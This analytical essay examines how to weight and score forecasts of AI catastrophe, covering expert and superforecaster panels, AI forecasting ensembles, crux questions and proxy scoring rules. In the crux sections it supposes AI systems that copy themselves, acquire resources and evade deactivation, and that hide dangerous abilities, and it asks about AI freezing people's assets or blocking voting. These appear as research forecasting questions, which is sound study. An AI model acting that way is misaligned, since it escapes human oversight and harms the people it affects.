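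### Longer horizons

All of the XPT's scored questions resolved within about three years. To find out whether accuracy carries over to forecasts for decades ahead, researchers need old forecasts that were precise enough to score, and there are very few. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* reports that past long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge and rarely include the forecaster's level of confidence. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gives as one example a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and people could still argue about whether that came true.

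The best exception is a set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and generalists estimated the risk of rare geopolitical changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that the specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national boundaries. In Tetlock's earlier research on forecasts for one to five years, specialists had struggled to beat people from other fields.

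This gives some hope that knowledge of a subject can help with forecasts 25 years ahead, though the benefit seems to depend heavily on the subject. It doesn't show whether the people with the best short-run scores also did best in the long run, as performance weighting requires. Forecasters on both topics also had past cases to learn from, since several countries had already built nuclear weapons and many borders had already moved.

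The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the institute plans to compare short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he has, the result would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

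### The choice of test questions sets the weights

No earlier event closely resembles a catastrophe caused by AI. The rapid progress of AI itself may be the nearest thing to a resolved question about something unprecedented, and on this the XPT experts did better than the superforecasters. Three of the questions concerned tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened:

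| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would now give the experts more than 98% of the weight.

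The outcomes are not independent, however. AI progressed faster than most people expected, which explains much of the surprise on all four questions. If the four outcomes count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is presumably somewhere between that and the figure that assumes independence, but four questions are too few to determine where.

To see how much this matters, suppose a government applied these ratios to the running example, treating the experts' record as the concerned group's and the superforecasters' as the skeptics':

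| Weights (concerned to skeptics) | Mean | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 1, if the AI questions are independent | 19.7% | 18.7% |
| 3 to 1, if they are a single surprise | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 1 to 1, if all 38 questions count | 10.1% | 1.7% |

The weights depend almost entirely on which questions are scored. Questions about climate technology would have favored the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. One explanation is that specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

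Hanea and Nane advise taking seed questions from the field of interest, which favors the AI questions. But an AI benchmark measures how capable the systems are, and the two groups also disagree about what happens once the systems are very capable. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would win a gold medal in 2025 could still be wrong about how likely it is to kill a tenth of humanity.

More recent scorings show the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by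 July. Todd, who is also a member of the LEAP panel, had forecast that AI systems would score 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% in September 2026.

Weights based on this ranking would give the most influence to company leaders, some of whom also give very high estimates of the risk. But executives have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress whatever the evidence, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look skilled when progress is rapid. Eighteen months of fast progress is closer to one observation than to dozens. The ranking would also look different if it used questions about economic output and employment, since most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on either by now.

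The research group Epoch AI looked at the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts were very accurate on some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, where they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. But they predicted 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks where the result was 82%, and they underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half.

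The survey had too few unworried participants to show whether people who worry about AI are better forecasters. Participants who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the questions for 2025 as those who expected this later, even though the two groups had very different views of the future.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have a much longer record of resolved forecasts than any human panel. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a regularly updated test with 1,000 automatically generated questions. Some are about data series, such as share prices or economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

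In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

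In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI systems to forecast catastrophe. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute reruns the models weekly to update the forecasts.

 The launch ensemble had two models from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5), and AIRO's headline forecast is their unweighted median. For a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the models' forecasts of September 10 had the following medians, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's are from May and June:

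| By | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If the median is the midpoint of the two middle forecasts, as is usual, both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore gave fairly similar forecasts, between 4.5% and 7.5%, and how low the fourth forecast was has little effect on the median.

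The ForecastBench result is weak support for these numbers, though the institute cites it as some reason to trust AI forecasts. The institute chose AIRO's models for their scores on an index of general capability, while the systems it named as matching superforecasters came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized forecasting systems are about six months ahead of general models like ChatGPT and Claude. A system can also join ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, which is a very short test for a forecast about 2100.

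An AI system's skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another either. Alexander reports that the models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions.

Even if AIRO's models were as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions, we still would not know whose view of catastrophe to accept. The XPT superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and AIRO's is almost six times as high. Some of the difference may come from four years of news about AI, but forecasters with equal scores on short-run questions can give very different forecasts for 2100.

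It is also doubtful whether four models count as four forecasters. They learned from much of the same text, and two companies built all of them. Suppose their errors are equally large and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Averaging n models then reduces the error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. With ρ = 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent forecasters, and with ρ = 0.8 they are worth about 1.2. Adding more models would barely help in the second case, since even a thousand would be worth only 1.25. Researchers can estimate ρ on ForecastBench, but the correlation could be higher for catastrophe, where there are no past cases and the models may rely more on what people have written about the risk.

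The gap between 1.5% and 7.5% shows that the models are not copies of each other, but all four could still be too high or too low for the same reason, so their errors may not be independent. Their errors may also overlap with those of human panels, because each model searches the web before it answers and could easily find the XPT and LEAP results. If the models did find them, pooling AIRO's 6% with LEAP's 2% would count some human judgments twice.

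Human and AI forecasters have already made the same mistake about AI once. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them.

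## Near-term events as stand-ins for the catastrophe

AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 is evidence about the forecasters, and favors the XPT's experts, who gave it a higher probability. It may also be evidence about the catastrophe itself, regardless of who predicted the medal. But a forecaster who had given the medal a 2% chance could still decide that skill at mathematics has little to do with killing a tenth of humanity, and one who had expected it might have already allowed for it in her forecast for 2100.

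A stand-in question is one that will resolve soon and whose answer should change beliefs about the catastrophe. Each forecaster has to say in advance how the answer would change her forecast of the catastrophe, but no one has to decide which forecasters are better.

### How far one answer can close a gap

Suppose a forecaster gives a near-term event the probability c. She would put the risk of catastrophe at p₁ if the event happens and at p₀ if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, her forecast today must be

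p = c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀.

The right-hand side is also the average of the forecasts she might hold once she knows the answer, so her expected later forecast equals her current one. If she expects to be more worried on average in 2030, her forecast should already be higher today.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example of this rule from the 22-person debate of 2023. One skeptic had guessed a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, and then realized that "maybe that means my forecast is too low". They raised it from one in 100 million to one in 10 million.

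The rule also limits how likely a skeptic can think it is that their forecast will rise sharply. Someone whose forecast is 0.12% can give at most a 12% chance to later raising it to 1% or higher, and at most a 0.6% chance to raising it to 20% or higher.

Now add a skeptic, who gives the same event the probability d and would move from q to q₁ or q₀. An observer who gives the event the probability w expects the concerned forecaster to end up, on average, (c − w)(p₁ − p₀) below her present forecast. The observer expects the skeptic to end up (w − d)(q₁ − q₀) above his. As long as the concerned forecaster remains the more worried of the two, the gap between them should therefore shrink by

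(c − w)(p₁ − p₀) + (w − d)(q₁ − q₀).

If all three agree on the event's chances, the question won't narrow the gap between the two forecasters on average. The answer may move both of them a long way, but the cases that bring them together exactly balance the cases that drive them apart.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The question is whether an AI-related accident will kill at least 1,000 people by 2030:

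| | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 40% | 5% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| Catastrophe, if the accident happens | 30% | 1% | 29.0 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 13.3% | 0.07% | 13.3 |

The concerned group expects the gap to shrink by 0.3 points on average, entirely because the skeptics will raise their forecasts. The skeptics expect it to shrink by 5.8 points, entirely because the concerned group will lower its forecasts. An outsider who gives the accident a 20% chance expects the gap to shrink by 3.5 points.

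The effect of an accident also depends on the scale used. It would widen the gap in percentage points but narrow it in log-odds, from 5.3 to 3.7, because the skeptics' odds would rise more than eightfold.

Learning the answer to one near-term question could in principle close almost the whole gap between two forecasters. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which one puts at 1% and the other at 44%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, because they would already disagree less if they did. That reasoning doesn't hold for these two, who could keep disagreeing about growth until 2030. It would take evidence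 to show whether the real skeptics and the real concerned group resemble them.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The 2023 debate was an attempt to find out through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The organizers chose 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of them.

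For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median forecasts changed very little, from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political reaction to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had just come out. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

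The main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100 as much as possible on average. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the most promising ones into precise questions, and participants answered 33 of these in about ten minutes each and four others in about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened. The organizers then used the law of total probability to calculate the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen. They dropped 13 of the 647 sets of answers, some because the answers implied a negative probability.

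The best crux was the finding that Karger described in the 2024 interview, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report this by the end of 2030. Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, 49 had this as the question that would do most to bring them together. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the result for the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

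| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if METR reports the finding | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

For w, they use the log-odds pool of the pair's two forecasts of the finding, which is 22.2%. The formula gives an average narrowing of 1.04 points, or 4.6% of the gap. The published figure is 5.35% because the study measures disagreement differently. It uses what each person would gain in log score from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For two probabilities, this equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds.

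On either measure, almost all the narrowing comes from Yael, who would become less worried if years passed without the finding. Blake's forecast would hardly change. The median skeptic would react far more strongly than Blake, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

Several such questions together might close more of the gap, but nobody can calculate how much from these data because the organizers didn't ask how the cruxes depend on each other. An AI that can copy itself, for example, probably makes several other alarming events more likely. The period is also short. Most of the years before 2100 in which a catastrophe could happen come after 2030, and the two groups may expect similar things until then.

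Some events could be useful warnings even though they do little to narrow the gap between forecasts on average. One question asked about two AI-related disasters by 2030, with a death toll or cost threshold ten times as high for the later one. The median skeptic would raise their forecast of AI catastrophe to 1.3% if both disasters happened, but gave that only a 0.25% chance.

### Disagreement about what an event would mean

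A stand-in can bring forecasts closer together only if people also roughly agree on what it implies. Participants often disagreed even about whether an event would make catastrophe more or less likely. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If it did, ten participants would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them, and four would leave them unchanged. Vincent, from the concerned group, would raise the probability to 60%, because such growth would require very powerful AI. Stella, from the same group, would lower it to 1%, because people would have to be controlling AI successfully to get that growth from it.

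The concerned group disagreed even on the METR question. Ume would lower their forecast from 60% to 3% if METR reported the finding. Ume thinks a dangerous system with those abilities would either hide them or have already used them, so a system that openly demonstrated them would probably be safe.

The question that would most widen the gap was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimate of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would keep the same estimate either way. Because Claire thinks it much less likely than Riley does that the researchers will change their minds, the pair's combined forecast implies that Riley's estimate will probably rise and that their disagreement would grow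 by about 10%.

This was also the concerned group's most informative question resolving by 2030. The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Both groups would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. That is reasonable if their peers would change their minds only after seeing strong evidence, but then the evidence would be the better stand-in. Opinion could also shift because of fashion or because new people joined the group.

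Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk based on whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% up to 2030, or whether the government required AI systems to be tested before release. But these were ten-minute forecasts, and different wording might have given different results.

### The next thousand years

The groups came much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. It counted extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a collapse in well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group's median for at least one of these was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. They differed mainly on timing:

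| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their disagreement about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 therefore seems to be partly about how fast AI will progress, which near-term events could eventually clarify.

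The groups agree less than one might think from the 40% and 30%. They could reach similar totals while expecting different disasters, and their median forecasts that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were still 12% and 0.02%. A thousand-year forecast is even harder to score than one for 2100.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find stand-ins more systematically by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named earlier events that would change this estimate, usually in sequence, such as one by 2030 and another by 2050. Each event is a branching point in a tree, and every branch ends with a revised probability of extinction.

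The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the questions that passed this screening got about 20 minutes each. The rating measures how much knowing the answer would improve a person's expected log score on extinction, as a share of the improvement from knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. An event rates highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

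Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites (p = 0.025). The most informative new question, which asked whether AI systems would freeze many people's assets, stop them from voting or restrict their movement, scored 3.55%. The most informative question from the forecasting sites scored 0.28%.

The method probably produces better questions, but the comparison was biased in its favor. The researchers had screened their own questions partly by how informative these same eight people found them, and had chosen the others for their popularity. All eight were also skeptics from the 2023 debate, and with so few people, one high rating could raise a question's average. Even the best new question for 2030 removed less than 4% of the uncertainty.

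A tree can also help two people find where they disagree. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests filling in another person's tree with one's own probabilities. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public do something similar with four of the most informative questions, in a series that runs until July 2100.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

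The speed of AI progress is itself a stand-in, and the LEAP panel's 2026 conditional forecasts vary with it. The panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% in the rapid scenario, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%.

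Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Moving from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by 5.4. That is a large effect for one variable, but the concerned group's odds in the 2023 debate were 208 times the skeptics'. If rapid progress multiplied both groups' odds by 5.4, as it does in the LEAP medians, both groups would become more worried, but their odds would still differ by a factor of 208.

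AIRO uses a stand-in that resolves much sooner. Each of its four models forecast the highest score that any AI system would have on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, on March 10, 2027. The median forecast was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose when the model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, and that the ensemble's forecast rose by a factor of 1.42. If a high score would raise a coherent forecaster's probability of catastrophe, some lower scores must reduce it.

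By spring 2027, the institute could check whether the models' forecasts have moved as the models predicted. It would have to keep asking the same models, however, because adding a new one could change the headline forecast even if no existing model had changed its own.

### Medians that don't add up

LEAP's medians have already shown that a panel's answers can look inconsistent even when every member is coherent. Three people are enough to produce the effect:

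| | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Person B | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Person C | 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% | 2% |

The first three medians imply an overall risk of 6%, three times the actual median. Each median can come from a different person, so together they may not match any one person's forecast.

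The real medians are inconsistent in the same way. In the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned group's medians were a 40% chance of the finding, a 20% risk of catastrophe with it and a 12% risk without it. These imply an overall risk of 15.2%, but the group's median was 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end. The skeptics' medians for the three periods of the next thousand years add up to 39.6%, but their median for the whole span was 30%. To find out what a panel expects to learn from an event, an analyst should do the calculation for each person and then take the median of the results.

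### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast reflects what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. A forecaster might become more worried if governments regulated AI strictly by 2030, because they would probably do so only after something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered this way, so they decline to say which events the participants considered good or bad in themselves.

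The LEAP forecasts therefore do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Rapid progress might come with fierce competition between companies, which could be dangerous at any speed. A world where a government forced AI to slow down would also differ from one where progress slowed because the research had become harder.

A stand-in only has to help predict the catastrophe, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. Whether a link is causal does matter when someone uses the forecasts to choose a policy.

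One possible remedy Alexander describes is to split a conditional forecast by everything else that might explain the result. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast but not for an AI system. No study has shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the effect. But the game's rules are fixed, and nobody knows all the factors that matter for AI.

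### The link that nobody scores

The main objection to stand-ins is that their link to the catastrophe is itself an unscored judgment. By 2031 everyone should know whether METR reported its finding, but they will not know whether the answer should have moved Ume from 60% to 3% or the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1%. A forecaster could predict every near-term event correctly and still be badly wrong about what those events imply for 2100.

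Forecasters may attach different meanings to the same answer. A person who already fears AI may take a "yes" on the METR question to mean a system escaping from powerful governments, while a skeptic may imagine a system passing a test on a technicality. One skeptic, James, wrote that the abilities might exist only in a "Yes, but only barely" form.

The best reply is that stating the links commits forecasters in advance to how they will update. Without that commitment, a skeptic can dismiss each new warning sign, and a concerned forecaster can treat each quiet year as irrelevant. If METR reports the finding and the skeptics' median stays at 0.12%, anyone can see that the skeptics did not update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest making this comparison when their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

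The commitment is loose, because a forecaster will also have learned many other things by then. Someone who said she would move to 1% might reasonably stay at 0.12% if METR's finding came with evidence of better safeguards. Even if she did move to 1% as promised, that forecast could still be wrong.

Researchers could score some links by choosing two events that will both resolve. They might ask forecasters how a test result in 2027 would change their forecasts of deaths from AI-related accidents by 2030, then score the forecasts for whichever result occurred. That would show who is good at judging what one event implies about another a few years later. Applying these scores to forecasts for 2100 would again require assuming that accuracy on ordinary, short-run questions carries over to an unprecedented catastrophe.

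## Proxy scoring: judging forecasters against an estimate made by others

A stand-in question can take years to resolve, and even then nobody can score what forecasters said it implied about the catastrophe. Proxy scoring compares each forecast with an estimate made from other people's forecasts, which organizers can do the day after they collect the forecasts. Forecasters then get paid whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so they lose the incentive to report zero for extinction. But errors in the estimate make the scores less reliable.

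### What the proxy has to get right

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the Brier score with a proxy, meaning an estimate of the event's probability. If a forecaster reports r and the proxy turns out to be Z, her penalty is (r − Z)². She doesn't know Z when she answers, so what matters is the value she expects it to have on average, m:

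expected penalty = (r − m)² + variance of Z.

Her report affects only the first term, so her best report is m. If m equals the probability she believes, she does best by reporting honestly. Witkowski and colleagues call a proxy with this property unbiased, and prove that squared error against a proxy is a proper score if and only if the proxy is unbiased. An unbiased proxy can still be very noisy. For example, the outcome itself is unbiased, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects it to be 0.2 on average, but it will be either 0 or 1.

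An unbiased proxy also ranks forecasters correctly on average. The expected difference between the penalties for two forecasts, r₁ and r₂, is

(r₁ − r₂)(r₁ + r₂ − 2m),

which depends on the proxy's mean but not on its noise. Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove a more general version. They also show that a proxy with the right mean and less noise than the outcome makes it easier to tell which forecaster is better. In one simulation, they compared a correct model of how much a share price fluctuates with three worse models. When they used daily price changes, the test statistics were between 0.8 and 1.0, far from significant. With price changes every five minutes, the statistics rose to between 3.5 and 4.0. But those prices are measurements, while a proxy for AI catastrophe has to come from opinions.

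Forecasters who expect the proxy to be biased have reason to shift their reports by the same amount. A skeptic who believes 0.12% and expects the proxy to be one percentage point too high should report 1.12%, more than nine times what she believes. The same bias would hardly matter on a question where she believes 40%. Witkowski and colleagues accept that proxies made from forecasts will be slightly biased, but think forecasters probably won't know the bias well enough to exploit it. That is plausible in a tournament with a hundred new questions, but less so for the skeptics and the concerned group, who spent eight weeks arguing with each other and could easily guess roughly what the other side would say.

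Even a well-calibrated proxy can be biased from the point of view of a forecaster with her own evidence. In the first urn story, Ada draws three red balls and believes 89%. Suppose the organizers score her against Ben's forecast, which he will base on three separate draws. Ben starts at 50%, and three draws will usually leave him less certain than he would be if he also knew Ada's. She expects his forecast to average 61%, so she gets the best expected score by reporting 61%, which hides most of her evidence. If Ben could draw a hundred balls, she would expect his forecast to average almost exactly 89%, and she would do best to report what she believes.

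### Correcting for a noisy proxy

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start with a proxy that is often wrong and correct the scores for its errors. Their proxy is a yes-or-no answer. Let u be the chance that it is "no" when the event happens, and f the chance that it is "yes" when the event doesn't happen. Let S₁ and S₀ be the ordinary scores that a forecast would get if the event did or did not happen. The corrected scores are

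after a "yes": ((1 − f)S₁ − uS₀) / (1 − u − f),

after a "no": ((1 − u)S₀ − fS₁) / (1 − u − f).

A forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. With u = 20% and f = 10%, the corrected scores are 0.811 after a "yes" and −0.046 after a "no". If the event happens, the forecaster gets 0.811 four times out of five and −0.046 otherwise, for an average of 0.64. If it doesn't happen, she gets 0.811 one time in ten and −0.046 otherwise, for an average of 0.04. Her average score is therefore the same as if the organizers had known the outcome.

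This works with any proper score, but someone has to find u and f without knowing any outcomes. Liu and colleagues estimate them from the forecasts. They turn each forecast into a "yes" or "no" by drawing at random with the stated probability. Then they measure how often one forecaster's answer is "yes", how often two forecasters' answers to the same question are both "yes", and how often three are. These frequencies give three equations in u, f and the share of events that happen. The equations have two solutions, because the pattern of agreement would be the same if everyone reported the opposite of what they believe. To choose between them, the organizer has to know whether such events happen more or less than half the time.

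The method also requires many similar questions that are independent of each other, such as whether each of many studies from one journal will replicate. The forecasters' evidence must be independent once the true answer is fixed, meaning that they tend to agree only because their evidence reflects that answer. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition, because there aren't hundreds of similar, independent catastrophes to ask about, and people who have read the same essays tend to agree whether or not the essays are right. An organizer who applied the method would mistake that agreement for accuracy.

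Rare events cause another problem. Suppose forecasters say 5% on average when a disaster is coming and 1% when it isn't. Then u is 95%, f is 1%, and the formula divides by 0.04. Someone who said 20% would get a penalty of 14.9 whenever the proxy was "yes", whereas the ordinary Brier score never exceeds 1. These penalties would average out correctly only over a very large number of questions.

### The choice of average decides who is accurate

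Under squared error, two forecasts tie when the proxy is exactly halfway between them. A lower proxy favors the lower forecast, and a higher one favors the higher forecast. The point halfway between 0.12% and 20% is 10.06%, which is also their mean. Scoring the two groups against their mean therefore has to produce a tie, whatever the true risk is. Other proxies made from the same two forecasts give very different results:

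| Proxy | Value | Skeptics' squared error | Concerned group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.06% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Log-odds pool | 1.70% | 0.00025 | 0.0335 |
| Mean, extremized from 50% by a factor of 2 | 1.24% | 0.00012 | 0.0352 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized from 0.1% by a factor of 2 | 23% | 0.053 | 0.00095 |

The skeptics' error is more than 130 times smaller than the concerned group's when measured against the log-odds pool, and over 280 times smaller against the extremized mean, the proxy Witkowski and colleagues used in their tests. But if the log-odds pool is extremized from a starting point of 0.1%, the concerned group's error is about 55 times smaller than the skeptics'. The evidence about AI is the same in every row, so the organizer's choice of proxy determines which group scores better.

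If the organizer uses the mean, the group that scores better depends on how many forecasters from each side were invited. With 12 skeptics and 10 concerned forecasters, the mean falls to 9.2%, and the skeptics' squared error is about 30% lower than the concerned group's. Two more concerned forecasters and two fewer skeptics would reverse the result.

Which group is more accurate also depends on the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, the two groups tie when the proxy is 4.2%, so a proxy of 5% would make the concerned group more accurate by log score, but the skeptics would be more accurate by squared error.

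Using proxy scores as weights makes the circularity worse. Suppose an organizer starts with the log-odds pool of 1.7% and weights each group by the inverse of its squared error against that pool. The skeptics get 99.3% of the weight, and the new log-odds pool is 0.125%, almost exactly their own forecast. This result follows entirely from the decision to average log-odds, though the organizer might mistake it for evidence that the skeptics are better forecasters.

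On questions that resolve, outcomes can show which way of averaging forecasts makes a good proxy. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, scored language models against combinations of other models' forecasts. Simple means and medians could perform poorly as proxies, while an extremized log-odds pool gave scores that consistently correlated strongly with accuracy. They could establish this only because the questions had resolved, so the result can't settle which proxy suits AI catastrophe.

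### Tests on questions with known answers

Proxy scores identify good forecasters on ordinary questions. Witkowski and colleagues tested them on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which produced geopolitical forecasts for the US intelligence community. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. When based on 30 questions, proxy scores picked the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, presumably because a single outcome is very noisy.

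Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, asked whether such scores can also improve a pooled forecast. They ranked forecasters by how their answers related to other people's across many questions, using five methods that included proxy scoring and surrogate scoring. They then kept roughly the top tenth and averaged their forecasts. Across 14 datasets, the average Brier score was about 0.11 with each of the five methods. It was 0.145 for the plain mean of all forecasters and 0.16 for their log-odds pool extremized by a factor of 2. (These are half the published figures, which use a scale from 0 to 2.)

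The improvement was uneven. On the four Good Judgment Project datasets, averaging the selected forecasters did about as well as extremizing the log-odds pool of all forecasters, which requires no ranking. The largest gains came from two small MIT datasets, where selection cut the error of the mean by about two thirds. On another MIT dataset, with 20 forecasters and 90 questions, selection raised the Brier score from 0.24 to between 0.26 and 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Selection can make the forecast worse when many people share the same mistake, because agreeing with them is then a poor sign of skill.

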